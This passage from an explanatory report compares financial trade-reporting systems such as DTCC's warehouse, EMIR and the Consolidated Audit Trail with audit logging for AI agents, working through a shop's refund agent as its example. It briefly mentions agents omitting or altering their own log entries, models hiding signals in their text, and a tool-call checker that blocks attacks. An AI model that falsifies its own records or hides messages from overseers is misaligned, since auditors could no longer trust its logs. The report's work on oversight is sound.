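| A | Bank | $6 million | Bank owes fund $3.6 million |
| B | Fund | $5 million | Fund owes bank $3.0 million |
| C | Bank | $2 million | Bank owes fund $1.2 million |
| Net | – | – | Bank pays fund $1.8 million |

The contracts cover $13 million in total and produce $7.8 million of payouts, but only $1.8 million changes hands. If the firms settle through CLS, CLS can also offset amounts across all its users. If a third firm owes the bank $1.8 million that day, the bank makes no net payment, and the third firm's money in effect goes to the fund.

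After the payout, the warehouse removes a contract on a single company because nothing remains to be done under it. An index contract, which covers many companies, continues without the defaulted company, and the warehouse amends the record to refer to a new version of the index.

The industry treats events that the warehouse generates as legally confirmed, according to Garratt, so the two firms do not have to confirm them with each other. This saves work and speeds up payment. In 2006 firms waited ten days after an auction for their money, and by early 2009 DTCC had cut the wait to five business days.

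### The Lehman default

Lehman's bankruptcy in September 2008 severely tested this process and the public's understanding of the difference between gross and net amounts. Rumours put the market's exposure to swaps on Lehman at $400 billion. DTCC announced that, based on the warehouse's records, sellers would owe around $6 billion net. On 21 October the warehouse processed $72 billion of contracts, and net sellers transferred about $5.2 billion to net buyers.

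Netting accounts for nearly all the difference between the last two figures. The auction price was 8.625 cents on the dollar, according to the blog post *Auction Settles $400 Billion Worth of Lehman-Related CDSs* (2008), though the warehouse's records do not support the larger figure repeated in its title. At that price, sellers owed 91.375% of the amount insured. If they had paid each contract separately, they would have transferred almost $66 billion. The actual payments were about 8% of that.

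Chris Childs, who headed DTCC's derivatives services, said many news reports were wrong because journalists had used gross figures instead of net ones (DTCC's *The Story of The Depository Trust & Clearing Corporation*). But a net total does not show whether the sellers can pay. If one firm had owed most of the $5.2 billion and failed, its counterparties could have suffered heavy losses even though the total was small.

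Lehman was one of eight companies whose defaults the warehouse processed in October and November 2008. The annual report gives the total amount insured as $285 billion and the net payments as about $12 billion. An article by two DTCC executives gives the same net payments but a total insured of only $196 billion. The article's own table adds up to about $283 billion, so the annual report is probably right.

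The warehouse could do less about swaps in which Lehman was a counterparty. A default by a company that a swap covers produces a standard payout, but when a counterparty fails, each firm that traded with it has to close those contracts under its own master agreement and pursue the bankrupt company for anything it is owed. On 15 September DTCC stopped the automatic settlement of payments for the two Lehman subsidiaries, and later helped firms remove more than 300,000 positions from the warehouse.

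### Three defaults in 2024

Garratt describes three more recent cases. The amounts in the table are the notional value of the affected contracts, before any netting.

| Company | Date of the default | Swaps on the company alone | Index swaps that included it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avon Products, cosmetics | Announced bankruptcy filing on 12 August 2024 | Over 400, worth over $800 million | Over 7,500, worth over $243 billion |
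| Atos, IT services | 18 July 2024 | Over 90, worth over €135 million | Over 2,300, worth over €79 billion |
| Intrum, debt collection | 15 November 2024 | Over 1,800, worth over €5.6 billion | Over 2,500, worth over €342 billion |

The index figures count the full value of each contract, but a single company makes up only a small part of an index. In an index of 100 equally weighted companies, for example, $243 billion of contracts would include about $2.4 billion of protection on each company. Payouts would be smaller still after deducting the auction price and netting offsetting contracts.

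Atos announced on 24 July that a French court had opened restructuring proceedings, but the committee dated the default to 18 July, when Atos had requested them. In principle, a swap that ended on 20 July could pay out under that date, but not if the committee had dated the default to the announcement.

In the Intrum case, the organisers suspended the auction process until January because firms were worried about a clash with a quarterly payment date, 20 December, and a shortage of staff over the holidays. Software can calculate thousands of payouts quickly, but people still have to run the auction and check the results.

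From January 2024 to early April 2025, the warehouse processed over 36,000 trades for defaults, successions and other corporate events.

### Why firms still keep their own books

Firms that use the warehouse still have to keep their own records. Its procedures make regulated users solely responsible for meeting their legal record-keeping duties, and DTCC does not promise that the warehouse will satisfy them. A bank also needs its own records to value its contracts, manage its risks and prepare its accounts, and these must cover its loans, shares and other assets as well as its credit default swaps.

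A firm's records can also reveal mistakes in the warehouse. DTCC does not vouch for the data users submit. When it calculates payments for information only, it does not account for separate agreements between the two firms that might change what they owe. When it updates many contracts at once, for instance to apply a new set of contract definitions, its procedures leave the firms to review the results.

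Garratt notes that firms with credit default swaps still have to reconcile their whole portfolios continuously, but they can do most of this against one source. A bank with 300 counterparties can compare its books with the warehouse's records instead of exchanging lists with 300 firms, and contact a counterparty only when something doesn't match. The bank still needs its own books to check the warehouse's records.

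The same would apply to a shared log of agents' actions. The payment company would still need its own ledger, and the furniture shop its order records. The shared log might make discrepancies easier to find, but it would add an expense, at least at first.

### What the process depends on

The warehouse can process thousands of contracts together because their terms are nearly identical. Most follow ISDA's standard definitions, which specify what counts as a default and how to settle it. Older contracts lacked the auction terms, so ISDA drew up protocols that let firms add them. DTCC treats these contracts as covered unless one of the parties opts out of the processing, and does not check whether the firms signed the protocols. If every pair of firms had negotiated its own definition of default, DTCC would have to read each contract before it could calculate a payment.

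Standard terms would not help much if firms disagreed about the facts. DTCC's warehouse relies on the committee to decide whether a default occurred and on the auction to set the price.

The software also has to recognise the type of event. Debt restructurings are harder to automate than bankruptcies because, for some contracts, the buyer or seller can choose whether to trigger a payout. DTCC built a separate facility where firms can submit these choices, even for part of a contract. If the fund claimed on only $2 million of its $6 million, the warehouse would split the contract in two. If the organisers held no auction for contracts of that length, DTCC would normally stop processing the claim, and the two firms would have to settle it themselves.

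The furniture shop's refund only partly meets these conditions. A payment of $80 is a standard event, and a log could record the balance before and after it. But whether $80 was the right amount depends on the shop's returns policy and the state of the sofa, and no committee exists to decide that. Many agent actions, such as rewriting a file or negotiating with a supplier, are even less standard.

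Default processing might be a better model for incidents that affect many companies at once. If a faulty update to an AI model caused agents at thousands of shops to issue the wrong refunds, an outside body could establish once for everyone which version was faulty and when it was in use. The operator of a shared log could then find the affected actions. But there would be no equivalent of the auction price, because the shops' losses would differ and someone would still have to assess each claim separately.

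## How accurate and costly centrally reported trade records are

Firms register swaps with the Trade Information Warehouse partly because its record will bind both sides. Regulators have built much larger collections of trade data, which firms contribute to because the law requires it. These records do not bind the parties, so the results show how well central collection works without an agreed legal record.

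### Two reports of the same trade

The European Market Infrastructure Regulation (EMIR) requires both parties to a derivatives contract to report it to a trade repository within one business day, and to report again whenever they change or end it. If the bank and the fund in the earlier example were both in the EU, each would report their $10 million swap separately, possibly to different repositories. If one party were outside the EU, only the other would have to report. The repositories check and compare the reports, then pass the data to financial authorities, which use it to see who is exposed to whom. In 2025 the repositories received an average of 53 million new or updated records a day, according to the *2025 Report on quality and use of data* (2026), an annual review by the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the EU's markets regulator.

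The repositories first pair the two reports of a trade by looking for reports that name the same parties and carry the same Unique Transaction Identifier. They then match the paired reports by comparing them field by field, allowing small differences in some fields. If the bank and the fund use the same identifier but report different end dates, their reports pair but do not match. If the fund uses its own identifier, the reports do not pair, and a regulator could mistake one swap for two.

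TradeServ makes a similar comparison before it confirms a trade, so the bank and the fund must resolve the discrepancy to get a binding record. A repository accepts both EMIR reports even if they disagree, and the contract is valid either way. A regulator may question the firms, but the mismatch does not stop them from trading or getting paid.

### Pairing and matching rates

EMIR reporting began in 2014. According to the first official figures, repositories had properly matched only 40% of reported swaps, though some in the industry had feared a lower rate. ESMA released the figures after a freedom of information request, and FX Markets reported them in *Data reveals Emir swaps report matching rates at 40%*.

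In April 2024 the EU introduced new rules, called EMIR REFIT, with a common file format and a standard product identifier. At first firms struggled with the change. About 20% of records contained an error that led to a rejection, according to Cappitech's *ESMA Annual Report Provides Anticipated Year One EMIR REFIT Stats*, but the share later fell to between 1% and 2.5%. ESMA's indicators for the reports that repositories accepted also improved:

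| Share of records with the problem | Mid-2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| No matching partner report found (unpaired) | About 30% | About 10–12% |
| Outdated valuation | 25% | Below 5% |
| Missing valuation | Peaked above 25% in spring 2025 | About 10% |
| Blank or abnormal end date | About 11% | About 2% |

The repositories therefore paired roughly 88–90% of reports by the end of 2025. ESMA gives no matching rate for EMIR in the same review. The matching rate cannot have been higher than the pairing rate, since a report has to pair before it can match, and it was probably much lower. ESMA notes that matching is still a problem in a parallel reporting system for securities lending.

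Much of the improvement came from regulators contacting firms about specific errors. In one round, ESMA asked 18 national authorities to approach 86 firms about 228 problems. A year later, the number of misreported derivatives had fallen by at least half for 149 of those problems. Fines probably played a small part, as authorities across the EU imposed only €90,000 in 2024 for breaches of the EMIR reporting duty.

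Neither rate measures accuracy directly. If the bank and the fund both report a premium of 1% when they agreed on 0.9%, their reports match but are both wrong. If they report different premiums, at least one is wrong, but the comparison can't show which. ESMA acknowledges that it cannot attribute some discrepancies to one party in advance, so if the parties are in different countries, two national authorities may have to investigate.

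Two-sided reporting of agents' actions would have the same limitation. If the furniture shop's log shows a refund request for $800 and the payment company's log shows one for $80, a central computer could flag the difference within seconds. But someone would still have to find out whether the shop's software sent the wrong amount or the payment company misread it.

### Why full matches are rare

Low matching rates do not necessarily mean that firms are careless. If two reports have *n* fields to compare, and each field agrees with probability *p* independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is:

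P(full match) = pⁿ

If each trade record has 100 fields and the firms agree on each field 99.5% of the time, only about 61% of trades match in full (0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61).

| Agreement on each field | Full matches with 20 fields | Full matches with 100 fields |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.5% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% |

Real errors are not independent. A firm that enters the wrong product may get a dozen fields wrong at once, which concentrates the errors in fewer trades and leaves more trades fully matched. The share of trades that match in full could range from 50%, if no trade had more than one error, to 99.5%, if every error fell on the same trades. A matching rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many fields the repository compared and how the errors cluster. With 100 independent fields, even the early rate of 40% would correspond to about 99.1% agreement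 on each field.

A second phase of EMIR REFIT added more fields to the comparison, and ESMA found that some are hard to match by nature. One is the name of the index a contract depends on, which firms enter as free text. If the bank writes "Euribor 6M" and the fund writes "6-month EURIBOR", the reports don't match even though both name the same index. ESMA intends to develop a common approach to this field with national regulators and sees scope to exclude it from the comparison.

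Parties to a shared log of agents' actions would do better to compare a few fields, such as the amount, account, request number and result. They could keep longer material, such as the agent's instructions or stated reasons, as evidence without requiring two copies to match.

### Whether both sides should report

ESMA began a review of EU transaction reporting in June 2025 and published its recommendations in July 2026. The review covers EMIR, the securities lending rules and the rules on trades in shares, bonds and other instruments. ESMA's *Final Report on the Call for Evidence on a comprehensive approach* (2026) estimates the industry's operating costs for all three at €1 billion to €4.2 billion a year. The range is wide because ESMA scaled up a small survey in three ways.

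In a survey that the consultancy Deloitte ran for ESMA, firms named two-sided reporting as one of their three largest sources of cost. For non-financial companies, such as an airline that uses derivatives to fix its fuel price, it was the largest. Sending the reports costs less than resolving discrepancies afterwards, because staff have to investigate each one, contact the other party and submit corrections. Supporters of one-sided reporting argue that this is a poor use of money when the two reports contain mostly the same information. Deloitte also concluded that the work brought too little benefit to supervisors in such cases.

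The argument for two reports is that each can be checked against the other. Authorities can find trades that one party failed to report and see where the parties disagree about the terms. They can also follow risk as it passes through a chain of intermediaries. ESMA rejected a full move to one-sided reporting because authorities would lose these independent sources of data.

ESMA's compromise is to extend delegated reporting, in which one party reports for both. Banks and other financial firms already have to do this when they trade privately with smaller non-financial companies, and they are legally liable for the reports. The company has to supply any details the financial firm could not reasonably know. ESMA wants the arrangement to cover all non-financial companies that trade with financial firms. These companies make up about 55% of the firms with a duty to report but account for less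 than 10% of reported trades. Trades between two financial firms, such as a bank and a fund, would wait for more detailed rules.

The compromise gives up part of what ESMA set out to protect. If a bank prepares both reports from one database, they will almost always agree, whether or not the database is right. ESMA responds that firms would need stronger internal controls and would still have to exchange enough information before reporting. It would also keep the parties' separate duty to reconcile their portfolios with each other. The compromise seems reasonable for an airline with a few fuel contracts, but much less so for two large banks, whose errors could affect many other firms.

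ESMA's longer-term plan is a single "report once" system for all three sets of rules, which could be in place by the second half of 2031, according to Linklaters' *ESMA’s final report proposes annual net cost savings*. "Once" means that a firm would no longer report the same trade under several laws, not that only one of the two parties would report. ESMA expects the system to cut operating costs by 22–24% and to recover its cost in three to four years. Its estimate of the total benefit over ten years, at least €1.2 billion, is very uncertain because it is extrapolated from a group of firms whose own benefit was about €9 million.

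### One-sided reporting in the United States

US swap rules put the duty to report on one party. If a dealer trades with a fund, the dealer reports. If both parties are dealers, they use an agreed method to decide which one reports. For trades on an electronic platform, the platform sends the first report. Having only one party report avoids most of the cost of pairing and matching.

It also removes a way of detecting errors. With only one report, there is no second report to compare it with, so a lack of mismatches is no evidence that the data is right. Rules that the US derivatives regulator adopted in 2020 partly make up for this by requiring dealers to check the repository's data against their own books about once a month. The other party has to notify the dealer if it discovers an error but does not have to look for one.

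The cheapest design for AI agents would be a log to which only the deployer reports. The furniture shop could record its agent's refunds without any work by the payment company. However, the shop would be reporting on its own conduct, and if its software garbled the amount, the log might contain the same mistake. The log would show what the shop believed had happened, and an outsider would need the payment company's records to check it.

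### How the Consolidated Audit Trail links an order

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), a database of orders and trades in US shares and listed options, resembles an agent's records more closely because each firm reports only its own part of a longer chain of events. Regulators use it to investigate manipulation and reconstruct unusual market events.

Before the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), regulators relied on requests to brokers and on several separate audit trails. Combining them was slow and error-prone, according to a review by the US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), titled *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). In 2012 the SEC adopted Rule 613, which required the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the brokers' self-regulatory body, to build one system. The SEC approved their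 plan in 2016, and in July 2024 they reported that they had finished.

Suppose a customer asks Broker A to buy 1,000 shares. Broker A passes the order to Broker B, which sends it to an exchange. The table shows a simplified version of the reports, with invented codes.

| Who reports | Event | Codes in the report |
|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Receives the customer's order | Order A17 |
| Broker A | Sends the order to Broker B | Order A17, route R5 |
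| Broker B | Accepts the order from Broker A | Route R5, order B92 |
| Broker B | Sends the order to the exchange | Order B92, route X3 |
| Exchange | Accepts the order | Route X3, order E40 |
| Exchange | Executes the trade | Order E40 |

The CAT follows the shared codes from A17 to R5, B92, X3 and E40, and gives the whole chain a single identifier. Engineers call this a daisy chain. Each firm can use its own order number, as long as it shares a code with the next firm in the chain. But if Broker B reports route R6 instead of R5, the chain breaks, and an investigator who starts from the trade can trace it back only as far as Broker B. The SEC noted in 2016 that computers may be unable to link records at all if two sources have no sufficiently precise field in common.

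This method would suit AI agents better than EMIR's comparison of two full reports, because the firms' logs overlap only where one firm passes a message to the next. If both sides of each handover logged the same request code, a computer could connect the model's output to the $80 refund. An investigator could then compare the amount at each step and find where $800 became $80.

A complete chain would still not show why the model chose an amount or whether the shop's policy allowed it. It also would not settle a dispute by itself. The CAT serves regulators, and brokers have not agreed that its data overrides their own records.

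### Errors in linked records

FINRA shut down its older audit trail in September 2021, after judging the CAT accurate and reliable enough to replace it. FINRA's test allowed error rates in CAT data of up to 5% when first submitted and 2% after corrections. These limits date from the system's early years and do not show how accurate the CAT is now.

Even a low error rate leaves many errors in a database of this size. The CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024, so an error rate of 0.1% would mean 154 billion faulty events. Errors also compound along a chain, as they do across the fields of a report. If each handover links correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, an order with four handovers has about a 96% chance of a complete chain, while an agent task with 100 linked tool calls would have about a 37% chance. For agents, the error rate at each handover would have to be far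 lower, or investigators would have to accept gaps in many records of long tasks.

### The cost and who pays it

When the SEC approved the CAT in 2016, it expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a 2025 budget of over $248 million, more than four times as much. Their budget for 2026 is about $156 million.

Much of the overrun came from the volume of data. The 2016 plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, less than a tenth of the 2024 total. Price quotes for options alone rose from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025, and most quotes never lead to a trade. The forecast cost was about $3.80 per million records, while the 2025 budget was about $1.60 per million events at 2024 volumes. The comparison is rough, since a record and an event may not be the same unit, but it suggests the SEC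 underestimated the amount of data more than the cost of handling each item.

An agent log could have the same problem if it recorded every step. An agent may read hundreds of files and draft several plans before it changes anything outside its own software. A shared log of only the actions that affect someone else, such as payments and deletions, would be much smaller but would leave out some evidence about causes.

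The exchanges and FINRA run the CAT through a company, CAT LLC. Under its funding model, the buyer's broker, the seller's broker and the exchange or FINRA each bear a third of the cost. According to PolicyRisk's *Nasdaq Texas Bills Traders for Old Audit Trail Debts*, the exchanges and FINRA lent the company money to build the system and are cancelling those loans to cover $106 million, their third of one large block of past costs. Brokers have to pay their share in fees.

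The brokers objected to paying most of the bill for a system they did not control. Citadel Securities, a large trading firm, and a trade association sued the SEC, and in July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the funding plan, among other reasons because the SEC had not justified letting the exchanges pass their own third of the cost on to brokers. The court delayed the effect of its ruling to give the SEC time for an economic analysis, according to Bloomberg Law's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025).

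CAT LLC proposed the same basic model again that September over FINRA's objections, as FINRA's lawyer Johnson (2025) told the SEC in a letter. The SEC (2026) issued an order on the revised model in March 2026, and exchanges then announced a fee of $1 per million shares traded for May to December. CAT LLC also proposed changes to save $55–73 million a year, according to Katten's *A Leaner CAT for 2026*, and the SEC (2026) approved a modified version.

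The fight was hard to avoid because different groups decided what to collect, ran the system and paid for it. The SEC set the requirements without paying for them, and the exchanges could pass much of the cost to brokers, who had only an advisory role. *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, by the brokers' trade association SIFMA, blames the overruns on flaws in the CAT's funding and governance. SIFMA is an interested party, but the structure did give the people in charge little reason to economise.

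### The retreat on personal data

The original plan would have let regulators identify the customer behind each order. Brokers would have supplied names, addresses, dates of birth, account numbers and social security numbers, putting personal details of a large share of American investors in one database. Critics objected to the surveillance and the risk of data theft.

The SEC relaxed its requirements for collecting identifying details in stages. In March 2020 it let the exchanges and FINRA leave out social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it exempted the names, addresses and birth years of people in the United States. An order in January 2026 made these exemptions permanent, extended them to foreigners and companies, and allowed the exchanges and FINRA to delete the details they had already collected.

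Under the 2020 exemption, brokers submit a code derived from a customer's tax number instead of the number itself. The CAT uses the code to generate an identifier that is the same at every broker, so an investigator can see that one customer placed suspicious orders through three firms without learning the customer's name. To get the name, regulators ask the brokers, often through an electronic request system that dates from the late 1980s.

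The CAT has lost some speed as a result, but it can still do its main job of linking orders. A log of agents' actions could leave out personal details from the start, identifying the customer with the damaged sofa by a code while the shop keeps the name and address. The code would not make the entry anonymous, because someone might work out who received a refund from its amount and time.

### The SEC's proposal to take over

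On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to rescind Rule 613, according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC would take ownership of the Consolidated Audit Trail from the 29 exchanges and associations now responsible for it, and Congress would fund it through the SEC's budget. Exchanges and brokers would report largely the same data as before, but directly to the SEC or a body it chose, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

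SIFMA (2026) supports the proposal. When the SEC asked for views in April, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and the exchange group Cboe also favoured public funding, even though these organisations had fought each other over who should pay. Public funding would end the argument about fees, but the system would depend on Congress to provide enough money each year. Nasdaq and Cboe also want all exchanges to have equal access to the data, which they need to police their own markets.

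The proposal includes rules for clocks because investigators often need to know which of two events came first. Firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, check them before the market opens and during the day, and keep records of the checks for at least three years. Clocks used only for manual orders and certain later reports could be off by up to a second. Two clocks could each be off by 50 milliseconds in opposite directions, so timestamps alone cannot reliably order events less than 100 milliseconds apart. An agent log would have the same problem when several agents act on one account at once. Shared request codes would help, since a reply must come after the request it answers, whatever the clocks show.

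The SEC is taking comments until 25 January 2027 and has not given a date for a final rule. Until it adopts one, the exchanges and FINRA remain responsible for the CAT, and brokers continue to pay fees for it.

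## What AI agent logs record and what they leave out

Investigators can follow a share order through the Consolidated Audit Trail because each firm reports a code that it shares with the next firm. AI agent logs often lack such codes. Each company designs its log for its own purposes, such as finding faults or billing, and may have no reason to record another company's codes.

### One refund in four logs

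The furniture shop's $80 refund passes through four systems. The table uses invented codes and simplifies what such systems typically log.

| System | What its log holds | Codes in the log | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat interface | The customer's messages and the agent's replies | Chat C12 | The refund request and its result |
| Agent software | Messages to and from the model, the refund request, any retries and the result | Chat C12, response M77, tool call K3, payment P905 | What happened inside the model service and the payment company |
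| Model service | The input, the output and the model version | Response M77, tool call K3 | Whether the refund went through |
| Payment company | The amount, the account, the shop's credentials and the result | Payment P905 | The conversation, the model and the reason for the amount |

Only the agent software's log contains all four codes. If the shop deletes that log after 30 days and the customer complains after 60, an investigator can connect response M77 to payment P905 only by time and amount. That may work for a small shop, but a large retailer could send several $80 refunds in the same minute.

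The software could avoid this by sending K3 to the payment company with the request. Many agents connect to their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. Logging conventions for the protocol already cover "context propagation", according to TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure. This means passing an identifier with each request so that both sides can log it. The identifier helps only if the tool provider stores it and keeps it as long as the deployer does.

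For now, the deployer is responsible for most of the logging. The security company SenseOn points out that, under the protocol's specification, clients (the agent's side of the connection) should "log tool usage for audit purposes".

### Why agents are hard to identify

The payment company often cannot tell from its log that an agent sent the request. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites industry figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as having their own identities. Another 45.6% run agents on shared API keys, the passwords that programs use to connect to a service. If the refund agent, a stock-ordering agent and an employee's script all use one key, the payment company's log shows a single user.

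Giving each agent a number would only partly solve the problem, because "the agent" can refer to several things. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish four kinds of identity:

| Kind of identity | What it identifies | Refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The trained AI model | The model version that wrote the request |
| Agent | One configuration, with its instructions and tools | The shop's refund agent |
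| Workload | One running copy of a program | The copy that handled chat C12 |
| Delegated | Permission to act for a person or organisation | The shop's authority to issue refunds |

One agent configuration may run as thousands of copies at once, and changing its instructions can alter its behaviour without changing its name. Identifying running programs is the most mature of these areas. The SPIFFE standard gives each program a short-lived certificate, which proves which program is connected but not what it will do. OAuth, the usual standard for granting one service access to another, handles a single delegation well, but it cannot adequately trace permission when the shop's agent passes the task to a second agent, which passes it to a third.

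Swap dealers are easier to identify than AI agents, because a Legal Entity Identifier refers to one company for as long as the company exists. A shared log could identify each deployer by its Legal Entity Identifier and let the deployer number its own agents, versions and running copies. The payment company would then at least know which deployer to ask.

### Three formats for agent logs

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that gives software companies common names for the data they log. Its basic unit is the span, a record of one timed operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* sorts the fields for running an agent by how strongly it asks for them:

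| Requirement | Examples of fields |
|---|---|
| Required | Type of operation, AI provider |
| Required when available or applicable | Agent name, identifier and version; conversation identifier; requested model |
| Recommended | Response identifier, model that answered, amount of text processed |
| Only if someone opts in | Instructions to the model, message history |

A log can follow the conventions and still omit the customer's complaint and the shop's refund policy. Even the provider field is only a best guess, because many companies offer models through the same type of connection.

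The conventions also change often. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists changes to the AI fields in five successive releases, including a new name for the provider field. OpenTelemetry told developers of existing software to keep the old version as the default, so two firms can both follow the conventions and log the same fact under different names. The project has since moved the conventions to a separate repository, where they are still marked "Development", its label for work that is not yet stable. Companies already use them. According to the monitoring company Honeycomb, the coding agent Claude Code logs its conversation identifier, model and tool names under OpenTelemetry's field names.

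Sharif (2026), in *Agent Audit Trail*, proposes a format designed for audits. Each record has 12 mandatory fields, and each action belongs to one of seven types: tool call, tool response, decision, delegation, escalation, error or lifecycle event. A simplified record of the refund request might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Agent and version | The shop's refund agent, version 2.1.0 |
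| Action type | Tool call |
| Detail | Tool "refund", hash of the request |
| Phase | Before execution |
| Outcome | Success |
| Previous record | Its identifier and hash |

A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from data, and almost any change to the data produces a different code. Sharif uses hashes instead of raw inputs and outputs to protect privacy, so an auditor cannot read the $80 amount in the record. If the shop has kept the original request elsewhere, the auditor can check that it matches the hash, but otherwise the hash is of little use.

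Hashes could also show whether the shop and the payment company hold the same request, but a difference in format changes the hash too. If the shop stores the amount as the number 80 and the payment company stores it as the text "80.00", the hashes differ even though the firms agree. The hashes also cannot show which field caused the difference.

The August version of the draft added the "phase" field because a record written after an action cannot prove that anyone checked the action beforehand. For high-risk systems, the draft requires one record before any payment and expects another afterwards. "Success" in the first record means only that the agent had permission to proceed, so a careless reader could mistake it for proof of payment. Because the software fills in the phase itself, a timestamp from an outside service would be better evidence of when the record was written, but the format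 allows one without requiring it.

Sharif acknowledges that an agent that writes its own log could omit or alter entries, and recommends a separate recording program for agents with stronger forms of identification. Sharif argues that such a program has no incentive to falsify records. That is true, but the program may be under the control of the shop, which does have an incentive to falsify them.

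The draft has no official standing. Anyone can submit a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, and the IETF lists the March version of Sharif's proposal as an individual submission. The August version expires in February 2027 unless someone renews it. It misdescribes the international standard on AI logging as one about "lifecycle processes", which suggests it needs more review.

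That international standard is ISO/IEC 24970. The draft text, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), lists possible parts of a log entry: a time, a source, an event type, the data itself and a severity level. It groups the triggers for logging into normal operation, automated monitoring and human oversight. Organisations choose which events to log according to risk, and must explain and justify their criteria. According to the introduction, developers "cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running".

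The standard reached the final-draft stage in spring 2026 and was not yet final in June, according to Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* (2026). DIN, the German standards body, also lists the European version as a final draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### How the formats differ from a list of trade events

The Common Domain Model, which derivatives firms use to describe trades, has nine basic operations. Sharif's list of seven action types is similar in length but describes something different.

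| Format | What an entry describes | Who decides which events count | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry | A timed operation | The project, with additions in successive releases | Messages only if someone opts in |
| Agent Audit Trail | An action by an agent | The draft's seven types | Hashes of inputs and outputs |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | An event in an AI system | Each organisation, according to risk | Depends on the purpose of the log |
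| Common Domain Model | A change to a trade | The model's nine operations | Full terms before and after |

Two firms that see "quantity change" in their shared trade record know what happened to their contract, but a "tool call" in an agent's log could be a refund, an email or the deletion of a database. To be as informative as a trade event, a refund entry would have to show that the shop owed the customer $800 before the payment and $720 after it. Developers could define such entries for common actions like payments and bookings, but probably not for everything an agent can do.

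There is broad agreement about what logs should contain. IETF meeting slides on another log format list requirements that recur across laws and security standards, including timestamps, the identity of whoever acted, inputs and outputs, and protection against tampering. The details are harder to agree on. An IETF draft on checking agent records describes a test in which two independently written systems agreed on only a minority of shared test cases, partly because of an assumption that neither side had stated. Swap dealers avoid some of these disagreements by sending their trades to one matching service, which applies the same rules to both sides' versions.

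### What an auditor needs from a log

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, ask what a log must contain before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. They identify five requirements and propose ways to measure them:

| Requirement | Auditor's question | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions in the log; share of necessary fields kept for each |
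| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases recorded, such as retries and approvals; amount of activity missing |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether the agent followed the rules? | Share of rules that the log can decide |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain back to whoever started them |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the log? | A scale from no protection to signed records |

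Suppose the refund agent takes ten relevant actions and the log includes nine of them, but with only three of the six fields an auditor needs for each. The log covers 90% of the actions but contains only 50% of the required fields for those nine. A company that reported only the first figure would make its log seem much more complete than it is.

A log that covers the full lifecycle of an action, including failed attempts, could explain the missing $720. The agent may have requested $800, hit a spending limit and tried again with $80. If the log contains only the successful request, an auditor cannot tell whether this happened or the model mistyped the amount. Nian and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent tries to send an email, a policy check blocks it, and a person approves a modified version.

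They also prove that if a computer-checkable rule depends on a field that no relevant entry contains, the log can't show whether the agent complied. For example, if a shop requires a manager's approval for every refund but the log has no field for approvals, adding more entries won't show whether the agent followed the rule. The correct answer is then "undecidable" rather than "no violation found".

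Nian and colleagues support their argument with three sets of tests, all using their own tools. In the first, they scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects, found 617 security problems and classed 269 as critical. Tools that accept unchecked input from a model accounted for 64% of the problems. These figures are indirect evidence about logging, since a program can have a security flaw and still keep good records. They may also include many false alarms, as only 134 findings reached the highest confidence tier. When the team scanned the AI assistant OpenClaw with a later version of the scanner, automatic triage dismissed 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives.

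Aegis is a program that checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed record of the decision. In tests, it blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had selected and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, compared with 1 to 30 seconds for a typical model response. At that speed, 100 checks would add only about a second, so delay is a weak reason not to keep records. False alarms are a bigger problem because, at 1.2% per call, a task with 100 calls has about a 70% chance of at least one, assuming the errors are independent.

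Aegis records which program made a call but not the whole chain of agents and people behind it. It could show that the shop's software requested $80, but not that another agent had supplied the figure.

The last tests measured what an auditor can recover when the logs are gone. The researchers had models hide statistical signals in their text, then used those signals to identify which agent wrote each part. In groups of four to six agents, they attributed 82–87% of the text units correctly. After they removed all agent identifiers, attribution fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%, compared with 0–4.2% for other methods. Random guessing among four to six agents would be right 17–25% of the time, so the result without identifiers is unimpressive unless the measure is stricter than the share of correct guesses. The method also requires someone to add the signals in advance, and it cannot show whether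 an agent followed the rules.

No test combined all five requirements on one working system, and none covered commercial products. Nian and colleagues also leave open how firms with partial logs, such as the shop, the model developer and the payment company, could reach a joint verdict when none holds the complete record.

### When a log is sufficient

Wang (2026) offers a more general test in *Can ODRL Compliance Be Determined from Logs?*, a paper for a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) workshop on ODRL, a computer-readable language for permissions and duties. The test is whether two different histories could have produced the same log. If one complies with a rule and the other violates it, nobody can tell from that log alone which occurred.

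More formally, let L(h) be the log that history h produces and V(h) the correct verdict on whether h complied. The log is sufficient if, for all possible histories h₁ and h₂:

L(h₁) = L(h₂) implies V(h₁) = V(h₂)

Consider the rule that a manager must approve every refund:

| Possible history | Log without approvals | Log with approvals | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
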